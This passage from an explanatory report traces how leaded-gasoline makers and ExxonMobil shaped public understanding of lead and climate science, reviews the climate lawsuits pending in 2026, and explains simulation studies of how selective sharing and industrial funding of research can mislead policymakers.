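Kehoe also pointed to experiments on volunteers, in which the body eventually got rid of about as much lead as it took in. This suggested to him that people could live with a steady exposure. He believed lead did no harm below a certain level, which he put at 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood for infants and young children. American health authorities now consider 3.5 micrograms per decilitre a reason to follow up a child. A decilitre of blood weighs roughly 100 grams, so the two figures can be compared directly.

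Finding lead in everybody doesn't show that it is natural, since everybody may have been exposed, and a natural substance can still be harmful. Kehoe also counted as poisoning only what a doctor could diagnose, which left out the less obvious diseases the 1926 committee had worried about. Henderson had foreseen this problem. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes his 1925 testimony, in which he predicted that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary physicians would fail to recognise poisoning by inhaled lead.

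### What Patterson measured

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), was measuring the lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, but he kept finding too much lead in his samples. He traced the excess to the air, water and chemicals in his laboratory, so he filtered the air, purified the water, redistilled commercial chemicals himself, and made his staff wear gowns and masks. Other laboratories, including Kehoe's, did not take these precautions. Contamination inside those laboratories raised every reading, which made it hard to tell a clean sample from a polluted one.

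Patterson also chose better comparisons. Kehoe's "unexposed" people worked in a lead plant or ate from leaded pots. Patterson measured mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific, and datable layers of Greenland ice, which let him trace the rise of lead in the atmosphere. He estimated that Americans in the 1960s carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, and that city air contained about 2,000 times the pre-industrial concentration. He called the levels in modern Americans "typical" rather than natural.

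Later work suggests that he was cautious. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a 2025 review, puts the pre-industrial blood lead level at 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. The average American child had about 15 in 1978, more than 900 times as much.

A high lead level is not in itself evidence of harm, and Patterson's case for harm was weaker in 1965. He argued, largely by inference, that injury increases gradually with the dose and that doctors can see symptoms only when it is severe. Later studies supported him by finding effects on children's mental performance at lower and lower levels.

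The journal that published Patterson's argument in 1965 had first asked Kehoe to review it. Kehoe called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication so that readers would see Patterson's faults. He also conceded that nobody could hide the issue.

According to Needleman, people from Ethyl then visited Patterson and tried, in Patterson's words, to "buy me out through research support". He responded with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day shut down the company's operations. Afterwards the Public Health Service did not renew its long-standing contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute did not renew a large one. Patterson also claimed that some of Caltech's trustees had tried to get him fired, but the source is his own 1992 letter to Needleman. Needleman, who studied lead and admired Patterson, gives the order of events but cites no document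 explaining why the contracts ended. Retaliation is plausible, particularly for the oil industry's contract, but he does not prove it.

In 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified to a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie. Kehoe claimed that the air in Cincinnati contained less lead than before, despite the new traffic. His comparison was unreliable because his laboratory had taken more of its early samples at industrial sites. A week later Patterson cited figures from a national monitoring network that showed an increase in the same city.

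The industry still had influence in 1970, when the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) funded a review by the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy left Patterson off the panel and appointed Kehoe as a consultant. A DuPont scientist wrote two important sections. The industry publicised the 1972 report as proof that lead in gasoline was safe. But as *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* explains, the EPA did not base its health assessment on the report, because so many contributors had ties to the oil and lead additive companies.

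### The phase-out and the damage

The EPA issued its first health-based limits on lead in gasoline in December 1973, and a court upheld them in 1976. From 1975, new American cars also needed catalytic converters to clean up other pollutants. Lead ruins the converters, so refiners had to sell unleaded gasoline. Lead therefore left American gasoline partly for a reason unrelated to its danger to health or to Kehoe's test.

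The United States did not completely ban leaded gasoline for road vehicles until 1996, although several histories date the end of its use there to 1986. Japan had stopped using it by 1986 and most of Europe by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Some propeller aircraft still burn it.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost to childhood lead exposure. They started from national surveys that measured lead in the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. Because no comparable measurements exist for earlier years, they calculated how closely children's blood lead had followed leaded gasoline consumption from 1976 to 1993, then used consumption figures to estimate blood lead from 1940 to 1975. They worked out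 how many people born each year were still alive, and applied an earlier international analysis of how many IQ points children lose at each level of exposure.

"Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood" estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015, over half the population, had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. It put the total loss at about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each.

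The figures for the years of heaviest exposure come mostly from a model, which assumes that blood lead rose with gasoline use in the same way that it later fell. McFarland and colleagues point out that soil, paint and pipes may have complicated the relationship. The surveys also measured lead from every source, so the 824 million points are not all due to gasoline, although the researchers regard it as the main source over the period. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out everyone who died before 2015 or was born before 1940. The total is best treated as a rough estimate, because the method doesn't support a figure printed to the last point.

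### Deceit or sincere error

The companies deceived the public about the factories. They claimed to have taken every precaution, which DuPont's engineers knew was false, and blamed the men who died.

Midgley also misled people about the alternatives. In April 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that, as far as science knew, only tetraethyl lead would stop engine knock, although his own laboratory had found other additives that did. Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, was more careful at the conference a month later. He admitted that alcohol and some other fuels worked, but said the industry could not get the same result in the great volume of ordinary gasoline. Nobody at the conference challenged this debatable claim about supply.

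The companies' conduct over exhaust is harder to judge. Type Investigations (2000) accuses them of putting "a known poison" into gasoline for profit. That is true, but everyone at the 1925 conference knew that lead was poisonous, and the argument was about the dose. Few laboratories could measure small amounts of lead well until the late 1960s, so the companies could not have known in 1925 how much harm exhaust would do. But they knew they had no good evidence that it was safe, and from 1926 they had a committee's warning about what might go wrong.

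Kehoe probably believed what he said. Nriagu and Needleman both criticize him harshly, but neither cites a paper in which he privately admitted what he denied in public. Nriagu asserts that Kehoe knew his promise to stop sales "carried no weight", but gives no evidence of what Kehoe was thinking. Kehoe also recommended publishing Patterson's paper, which he would have had little reason to do if he were hiding the truth. Howard (2011), reviewing *The Polluters*, a history of industrial pollution, describes many of the industry's helpers as well-meaning scientists who thought they knew best, and Kehoe seems to have been one of them.

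But his confidence went well beyond his evidence. He told Muskie that few people would be as certain as he was, and he had ignored the lead he himself had measured in Mexican dishes. Like Fisher, he was not an honest doubter, but on the available evidence he was not a liar either.

Ethyl is harder to excuse because it chose to rely for decades on one laboratory, run by a man it paid who had no doubts that leaded fuel was safe. If Patterson's account of the visit is accurate, Ethyl's representatives were also trying to buy favorable results by 1965.

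## What oil companies knew about warming and what they told the public

Exxon left a much fuller record of its private views than the makers of leaded fuel did. Its scientists began studying global warming in the late 1970s, and in 2015 journalists published many of their internal reports. Two studies measured the gap between what the company believed and what it told the public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) counted the positions expressed in its documents. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked its forecasts against later temperatures.

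### What Exxon's scientists told their managers

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere. In the 1970s scientists understood the mechanism but disagreed about how much warming to expect and when it would be detectable.

In 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, showed the company's Management Committee an outside climate researcher's graph, which implied that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. According to an internal study from 1979, the most widely held theory was that the current trend in fuel use "will cause dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". The study also described the climate models as very uncertain.

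From about 1979 to 1982, Exxon ran three major research projects on warming. Its motives were mixed. A 1978 memo requesting a research team mentioned its "great public relations value", and a 1982 letter said the work gave Exxon "the credentials required to speak with authority in this area". The company ended the big projects in the early 1980s amid budget cuts but kept a small modelling group.

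Exxon's managers got a fairly balanced account. A briefing widely circulated among them in 1982 estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1 °C, and mentioned that a melting Antarctic ice sheet could flood Florida. It also said there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun, and that nobody was likely to detect it before 1995. Most climate scientists at the time would have accepted all of this, so the doubt in Exxon's early papers was largely honest.

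By 1988 the company's public affairs strategy was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. As with "Doubt is our product", the phrase alone does not prove that anyone was lying, and in 1988 the uncertainty was real. Whether the company misled the public depends more on what it said after the uncertainty had shrunk.

### The trade associations

Exxon also acted through industry bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the US oil industry, which had a task force on carbon dioxide. In February 1980 a Stanford engineer, John Laurmann, told the task force that continued growth in fuel use could have "globally catastrophic effects" by about 2067. The same year, the Institute's booklet *Two Energy Futures* called for more American oil, gas and coal. The historian Benjamin Franta has argued that the booklet misled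 readers about warming, which would put the start of the industry's campaign almost a decade earlier than in most accounts. But scientists still disagreed about the size of the problem in 1980, so the booklet is weaker evidence of manufactured doubt than what the industry published in the 1990s.

The Global Climate Coalition, which oil, coal, car and electricity companies set up in 1989, lobbied against limits on emissions. In 1995 its own technical advisers, including a Mobil scientist, drafted a primer on climate science. They wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied", and that rival theories offered no "convincing arguments against the conventional model". The Coalition cut the criticism of rival theories from the final version and kept stressing uncertainty in public.

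In December 1997 governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under which rich countries would cut their emissions. A few months later the American Petroleum Institute convened a group that included people from Exxon and Chevron to plan a campaign against it. Their draft plan, which leaked to the *New York Times* in April 1998, said they would achieve victory when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties became part of the "conventional wisdom". The planners may have believed the science was uncertain, but they defined success by what the public thought, whatever new research found.

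### Counting positions in 187 documents

When journalists published Exxon's papers, the company accused them of picking out convenient sentences and invited the public to read the documents. Supran and Oreskes, both then historians of science at Harvard, did so. They collected 187 documents that discussed climate change:

- 32 internal documents, 22 of which ExxonMobil itself had put online in its defence
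- 72 peer-reviewed publications
- 47 other publications, such as conference papers, speeches and pamphlets
- 36 advertorials, which are paid advertisements written in the style of editorials, from the *New York Times*

They coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that warming was real and caused by humans, whether it acknowledged or doubted that the effects were serious, and whether it doubted that anyone could solve the problem at a reasonable cost. A document could also take no position, or both acknowledge and doubt.

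Supran and Oreskes tried not to count honest doubt against the company. They excused any doubt that the world was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and any doubt that humans were responsible in documents from 1995 or earlier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reached those two conclusions in 1990 and 1995. The rule is generous to the company because many scientists had reached them sooner.

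One of the two researchers coded all the documents. Both then independently coded a random sample of 36 and gave 89 per cent of them the same overall rating on human-caused warming.

| Type of document | Took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused | Acknowledged it | Only doubted it, after the excuses | Doubted it was solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 20 of 32 | 16 (80%) | 0 or 1 | 3 of 32 |
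| Peer-reviewed | 47 of 72 | 39 (83%) | 1 (2%) | 2 of 72 |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 23 (66%) | 6 (17%) | 9 of 47 |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 3 (12%) | 21 (81%) | 23 of 36 |

The more people were likely to see a document, the more doubt it contained. Nine advertorials expressing doubt appeared in 1997, the year of the Kyoto negotiations. In one, Mobil wrote, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

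The internal figure depends heavily on the rule about early doubt, because all but two of Exxon's internal documents date from before the 1990 report. Without the rule, only 3 of the 18 internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming without also doubting it, while 11 did both and 4 only doubted it. That still leaves 14 that acknowledged it at least in part, compared with 5 of the 26 advertorials, which mostly gave newspaper readers only the doubts.

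Another difficulty is that the internal papers run from 1977 to 1995 and the advertorials from 1989 to 2004, so the comparison is partly between two periods. But Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern when they used only documents from overlapping years. The science also became firmer over time, so the later documents should have contained less doubt.

The results on seriousness are weaker. Of the 21 advertorials that took a position, 13 doubted that the effects would be serious, but the overall difference between the four types of document could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.11). The case rests mainly on the findings about causes and solutions, where the differences are far too large to be plausibly due to chance.

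Some advertorials also misused data. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran one called "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, who had produced the data, called its use there "very misleading", because one part of the Atlantic does not represent the whole planet and his results had no bearing on whether humans were causing warming.

### Checking Exxon's forecasts

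In the second study, Supran and colleagues searched the internal papers and peer-reviewed articles for forecasts of global temperature. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five published papers dated between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside researchers.

The researchers converted the old graphs into figures and compared each forecast, from its publication until 2019 at the latest, with an average of five temperature records. They made the comparison in two ways. The simpler one used degrees of warming per decade. But a forecaster can understand the climate well and still guess wrongly about how much fuel people will burn, so the second method measured warming relative to the extra heat that human activity traps:

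implied warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in trapped heat)

Trapped heat is measured in watts per square metre, and doubling carbon dioxide adds roughly 3.7. For example, if a model predicted 0.8 °C of warming while trapped heat rose by 1.6 watts per square metre, it implied 1.85 °C of warming per doubling. The researchers could then compare that figure with the real-world one, even if the model had assumed the wrong emissions.

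They counted a forecast as consistent with what happened if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed on the first method and 12 on the second. When they counted each graph or table once, however many scenarios it contained, 10 of 12 passed on the first method and 9 of 12 on the second. Their summary figure of 63 to 83 per cent is the range of these four results.

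They also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with those of assuming that temperatures would not change. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and a negative score means that assuming no change would have been more accurate. The 16 forecasts averaged 67 per cent on both methods, and those from Exxon's own models averaged 72 and 75 per cent. A set of 18 academic and government forecasts averaged 69 per cent. Black's 1977 graph scored worst, falling below zero on the second method, because it predicted too much warming.

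Exxon's forecasts predicted an average of 0.20 °C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 °C for academic and government forecasts. In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, Exxon's scientists also estimated when warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

The agreement between Exxon's forecasts and those of other scientists is better evidence of the company's honesty or dishonesty than the forecasts' match with later temperatures, because no one at Exxon in 1982 could have known that a forecast would turn out to be right. The agreement shows that Exxon had no private reason to think the mainstream view was wrong. The uncertainty in the company's average forecast was 21 per cent either way, similar to the 16 per cent for the independent forecasts, and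 neither range included zero warming.

In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2005 he told a television interviewer that the science could not yet show whether humans were responsible for warming. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good", though Exxon's own 1982 forecast implied a difference of about 1.3 °C.

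By the time Raymond wrote, his company's own researchers were contributing to IPCC reports that contradicted him. That would have made it harder for him to argue that he had changed his mind since the 1980s or had read different scientists. In the terms the D.C. Circuit applied to tobacco executives, he would have had to be unaware of something widely known in his own company, or indifferent to it.

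### ExxonMobil's objections

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, published a comment on the 2017 study in the same journal. Supran and Oreskes (2020) describe his objections and answer them in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*.

His best objection was that the study blurred Exxon and Mobil, which were competitors until they merged in 1999. Most of the internal papers on climate came from Exxon, but the advertorials from before the merger were Mobil's. A gap between what Exxon's scientists wrote and what Mobil told newspaper readers doesn't show that either company contradicted itself. The 2017 study sometimes made this comparison. For example, it compared a 1996 advertorial, which claimed that particles from burning fuel offset the warming, with the doubts of Exxon scientists in 1985. The 2023 paper also mislabels Raymond in one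 place as the head of Mobil in 1997, when he was running Exxon.

Supran and Oreskes replied that they had always recorded which company placed each advertorial, and that the merged company inherited responsibility for both. Inherited responsibility doesn't show what either company knew before the 1999 merger, but Supran and Oreskes also had evidence of that. In a 1983 status report, Mobil staff described scientists' concern that fossil fuels could warm the climate and raise sea levels by 15 to 20 feet, and warned that "restrictions on fossil fuel" use might follow. A Mobil scientist helped write the Global Climate Coalition's 1995 primer, two years before Mobil told readers that the role of greenhouse gases was unknown. Exxon published a pamphlet in 1996 that called the human effect on climate an "unproven theory". Each company's private record can therefore be compared with its own public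 statements, although Mobil's private record is much thinner than Exxon's.

Swarup also complained that the study covered less than 3 per cent of the advertorials in the *New York Times*. Supran and Oreskes answered that most of the advertorials were about other subjects and no more than 4 per cent took any position on global warming. In *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), they analysed 1,448 advertisements, treating Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil separately, and concluded that all three had misled the public.

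The company's third objection was that the coding was biased. Swarup relied on a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis, who argued that the method was neither reliable nor objective. He wrote that ExxonMobil had requested the review but did not mention that it had paid her. Supran and Oreskes point out the payment and add that no peer-reviewed journal has published her paper. Both facts are relevant, but neither shows that she was wrong.

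One weakness of the coding is that the person who did it knew what the study was about and could see which documents were advertisements. Barnes and Bero avoided this problem in their study of passive smoking reviews by using assessors who worked blind. Supran and Oreskes also had a stake in the dispute. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for part of the 2017 study, and both researchers have since given expert help to some of the plaintiffs suing oil companies. But a biased coder would have had to misread many plain sentences to produce a gap between 83 and 12 per cent. The 2023 study depends much less on judgement, because anyone can check a graph against a temperature record.

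ExxonMobil responded to the second study by saying that its understanding had "developed along with that of the broader scientific community", according to the news report *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. Supran and Oreskes had already accepted this about the company's research. It makes the advertorials harder to excuse, because the company used them to tell the public that scientists were much less sure than they really were.

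### How a company can publish openly and still mislead

ExxonMobil's main defence is that it has "continuously, publicly and openly researched and discussed the risks of climate change", and it offers a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles as proof. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it. So the case against ExxonMobil, unlike the one over "light" cigarettes, is not mainly about concealment.

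But the company's peer-reviewed papers had far fewer readers than the *New York Times*. Other authors had cited them a median of 21 times, which suggests an audience of perhaps hundreds. Most were highly technical, and many required a subscription. The *Times* had millions of readers, and Mobil, later ExxonMobil, bought an advertorial there every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, at about $31,000 each in 2016 prices. Someone could have read the paper every week in those years without learning that a company scientist had helped to write an IPCC report.

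Only 10 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications discussed the effects of warming. Most dealt with methods or with ways to reduce emissions. One scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, wrote or co-wrote 52 of the 72. His work was sound and he published it openly, but the company did not use it to present its views to the public.

In some ways publication helped the company mislead, because it gave executives the scientific standing that Exxon's staff had hoped for in 1982. Publication also limited the damage. Government and university scientists were doing the same research, so ExxonMobil never controlled the evidence the way Kehoe's laboratory did, and anyone determined to learn the truth could.

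Supran and Oreskes also found that the advertorials left out a financial risk. Twenty-four of the documents mentioned that limits on emissions could leave some fossil fuels in the ground, which would hurt a company whose value depends on selling them, but none of the advertorials did. Because so much of the material was public, an outsider could detect most of the gap without a court order, and could try the same comparison on AI companies.

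### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

Nobody has yet proved in court that an oil company deceived the public about climate science. New York's attorney general lost a 2019 trial against ExxonMobil, but that case was about whether the company had misled investors about how it accounted for future climate rules. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* reports that roughly two dozen local governments and nine states are seeking billions of dollars from oil companies. The Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group that supports the cases, sorts them by stage in *Big Oil Accountability Lawsuits*, and none of its categories goes beyond discovery.

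In the most important case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. They claim that the companies' deceptive marketing increased fossil fuel use and so contributed to heat and wildfires. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed in 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The companies, with the federal government's support, argue that only federal law can govern pollution that crosses state borders. Boulder replies that it wants compensation for local injuries and is not trying to regulate emissions.

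The justices may not decide that question. According to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*, several asked whether the Colorado ruling was final enough to review. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, and CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* notes that a 4–4 tie would let Boulder's lawsuit continue. The Court will probably not rule until spring 2027, according to KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026). A win for the companies could end many of the other cases, but it would not mean they had told the truth, because the argument is about which law applies.

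In the meantime, lower courts disagree. Maryland's Supreme Court dismissed three climate suits in 2026 because it found that local governments were using state law to regulate conduct around the world. In November, an Oregon judge rejected all but one of more than 20 requests to dismiss Multnomah County's suit, which includes a fraud claim and seeks over $51 billion, according to Multnomah County (2026). In Washington State, oil companies are trying to appeal a ruling that lets two tribes pursue their claims, according to *Oil Giants Fight For Quick Appeal Of Tribal Climate Suit Order* (Riley, 2026).

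Courts may also have to decide how much misleading talk the law allows. In December the Federal Trade Commission backed BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell against the District of Columbia's climate deception suit. It argued that the statements at issue were "puffery", product claims and alleged omissions that did not amount to deception (Lotshaw, 2026, *FTC Backs Oil Cos. Against DC Climate Deception Suit*). Puffery is vague boasting that no sensible buyer takes literally, so the label might suit a slogan about clean energy, but it fits badly on a claim that scientists do not know whether humans affect the climate.

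More evidence may also emerge. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that in October the Massachusetts attorney general, who is suing ExxonMobil for deception, filed previously undisclosed documents about the company's internal deliberations. In 2017, Supran and Oreskes had only 32 internal papers to work with, almost none of them from the years when the advertorials appeared.

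## How accurate studies can add up to a false picture

ExxonMobil misled newspaper readers with a graph of real measurements from the Sargasso Sea. Cigarette makers did the same with entire studies, promoting the ones that suited them. Historians can show that companies did this, but they have a harder time showing that it changed what people believed. Legislators had other reasons to move slowly on tobacco, since smoking was an ordinary part of life and the industry gave generously to politicians.

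Philosophers of science have built computer simulations in which they can add or remove a propagandist and leave everything else the same. Nobody in these simulations lies or fakes data, but a worked example shows why people can still end up with a false picture.

### Ten patients or a hundred

Suppose half the people in a group get a certain illness, and a product raises the figure to 55 per cent among its users. By chance, about half of the teams that each follow ten users will find five cases or fewer, and can truthfully report that users fell ill no more often than anyone else. If each team follows a hundred users, only about 18 per cent of teams will find fifty cases or fewer.

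Now take a reader who thinks it equally likely that the product is harmless (a rate of 50 per cent) or harmful (55 per cent). Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in light of evidence, tells her to multiply her odds by how much likelier each result is if the product is harmful. Every case of illness is 0.55 ÷ 0.50 = 1.1 times as likely if it is, and every healthy user is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9 times as likely. A study with four cases in ten therefore multiplies her odds by

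1.1⁴ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.78

and her belief that the product is harmful drops from 50 to 44 per cent. A study with seven cases would have raised it to 59 per cent.

Many small studies together matter, even though a single one hardly does. The table gives her final belief that the product is harmful after researchers have studied 1,000 users and found 550 cases, a typical result. The users were divided either among a hundred teams that followed ten each or among ten teams that followed a hundred each.

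| What the reader sees | 100 studies of 10 people | 10 studies of 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Every study | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Only the favourable studies | 0.003% | 14% |
| Every study, then the favourable ones again as if they were new | 0.4% | 96% |

With small studies, the manufacturer has about fifty favourable results to distribute, averaging 4.2 cases each. A reader who sees only these ends up almost certain that a harmful product is safe. With large studies, the manufacturer has about two favourable results. Each cuts her odds that the product is harmful by more than half, compared with a fifth for a small study, but two are too few to make her sure it is safe. The last row shows the effect repetition can have on a reader who has seen every study but doesn't notice that she is reading some of them twice.

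The reader did her arithmetic correctly, but she mistakenly treated the studies she received as a fair sample of all the studies that existed.

### A propagandist among honest scientists

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulate this kind of selection in a community of scientists who choose between two options. The scientists know that the first option succeeds half the time. The second succeeds slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than the first.

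Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that the second option is better. In every round, those who lean towards it try it a fixed number of times, while those who lean against it stick with the first, which gives them no new information. The scientists then apply Bayes' rule to their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. A run ends when all are more than 99 per cent sure that the second option is better, or when all have settled on the first.

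Policymakers do no experiments. They begin as sceptics, less than 50 per cent confident in the right answer, and each listens to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results, can reach every policymaker, and can use either of two methods to make them prefer the first option. In "selective sharing" he passes on other people's genuine results that favour the first option. In "biased production" he runs his own experiments, exactly as an honest scientist would, and publishes only the results that favour it. Weatherall and colleagues count a result as favouring the first option only if the second succeeds less than half the time. This rule is stricter than the one in the example above, and would leave the propagandist about 26 per cent of the ten-person studies instead of half.

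They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings and excluded the runs, never more than a tenth, in which the scientists reached the wrong answer. Without a propagandist, the policymakers lagged a little behind the scientists, but with one, under many settings, the policymakers were almost sure of the wrong answer by the time the scientists were sure of the right one.

As studies grew larger, wrong-way results became so rare that the propagandist could do almost nothing. When Weatherall and colleagues gave the community a fixed budget of 100 observations per round, policymakers did worse the more studies the scientists split it into. A propagandist who paid for his own research also benefited from small studies. With money for 1,000 observations, his best plan was to run 1,000 studies of one observation each and publish the 450 or so failures. A single study of 1,000 would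 almost certainly have come out against him.

Adding scientists helped policymakers against biased production, but under selective sharing it often left them worse informed. If each policymaker can follow only five scientists, he hears no more from them when the field grows from ten members to fifty, but the propagandist, who reads everyone, has five times as many studies to choose from. Sharing other people's work is also cheaper than producing it and harder to dismiss as industry science.

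Long debates could also do harm. In each round, the scientists pull a policymaker's belief one way and the propagandist pulls it the other. If the propagandist pulls harder, every extra round before the scientists agree takes the policymaker further from the truth. Earlier work on the same kind of model found that scientists often do better when they take their time, because they are less likely to settle on a mistake, so the extra time that helps them may harm the public.

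Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who wants to be fair and reports one result from each side every round. American broadcasters had to give controversial subjects this sort of balance from 1949 to 1987. In the model, the policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, or even two results picked at random.

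### Paying scientists who already agree

A company can also change which studies exist. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. In the 1970s cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats came before most heart attacks, and some thought that drugs that suppressed them would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, who were among the enthusiasts, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

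Drug companies funded the enthusiasts. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth did not change his views and kept his funding. He published prolifically and chaired an industry-organised conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. The quick measure became standard, even among researchers with no company funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

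Morganroth had favoured the quick measure before the companies hired him, so they had no need to corrupt him. Holman and Bruner call this "industrial selection", and they simulated it to check that it could work without corruption. In the simulation, twenty scientists compare no treatment, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Each scientist's method makes the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they are. A company funds extra trials for anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from someone already there, most probably someone who runs many trials.

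In this set-up, funding lets the chosen scientists produce more data and train more of the next generation. The more the company spent, the less likely the community was to find that giving no treatment was better. When all the scientists used the same unbiased method, the company had nobody to pick out, so its money made no difference.

Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that funded the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, because company grants had made the researchers the company favoured productive. The agency improved the result only if it ignored industry-funded trials.

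The company in this simulation knows each scientist's bias from the start, which no real company could. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) raise this objection in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* and build a version in which the company has to learn whom to fund from the results it sees. The company could still turn the field towards the wrong conclusion. The paper also cites reviews of drug trials, in which company-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent studies do but score at least as well on methodological quality. Barnes and Bero's comparison of reviews on passive smoking fits the same pattern, since quality did not explain the conclusions there either. Industrial selection is one possible explanation, but companies can also get favourable results by comparing their drug with a poor dose of a rival's, which quality checks may miss.

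A company can even fund sound research on another cause of the harm its product contributes to. Coca-Cola paid for work on exercise and obesity, and inactivity does contribute to obesity. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, explain why this tactic works on perfectly rational people. Someone who is sneezing may suspect a cold, but if she learns that the pollen count is high, she should think a cold less likely, because pollen would explain the sneezing. Likewise, the more of a rise in obesity people can attribute to inactivity, the less reason they have to blame sugary drinks.

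### What the simulations can and cannot establish

Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot prove tobacco propaganda delayed regulation, but they argue that it strengthens the historical case by showing the method could have worked. This seems right, though the support is limited. The policymakers in their model never suspect that anyone is filtering the evidence, and they start out inclined towards the wrong answer. Bruner worked on both main models, which adapt the same earlier one, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent results would be.

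The selective-sharing model also fits some historical cases better than others. In the model, the propagandist did badly when the true difference was large, because few studies then pointed the wrong way. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer so much that cigarette makers could not have relied on reassuring studies, and they mostly attacked the methods of the alarming ones. Passive smoking has a much smaller effect, so they had more reassuring studies to choose from.

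No one can infer a campaign from a lopsided set of studies either, because scientists often leave null results unpublished for reasons of their own, and a well-meaning journalist can skew the evidence without knowing it. The same difficulty affects real data on industrial selection. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20 per cent of the articles disclosed such a tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of support. Articles with ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work.

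Industrial selection would produce this result, but it would also happen if people who study users needed the companies' data more. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the money redirected anyone's research.

### What breaks the effect

Selective sharing depends on the audience not knowing what is missing. Medicine addresses this with a public register in which researchers enter each trial before it begins. In the example above, suppose the reader sees only the fifty favourable small studies but knows from a register that researchers ran a hundred. If she assumes the missing fifty each found six or more cases, her confidence that the product is harmful rises from almost zero to 98 per cent. Publishing every result would raise it to 99.3 per cent, so most of the protection comes from knowing how many studies there were.

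Larger studies also help, as does pooling small ones before publication so that the propagandist has no stray results to pick out. Policymakers who listen to more scientists are harder to fool.

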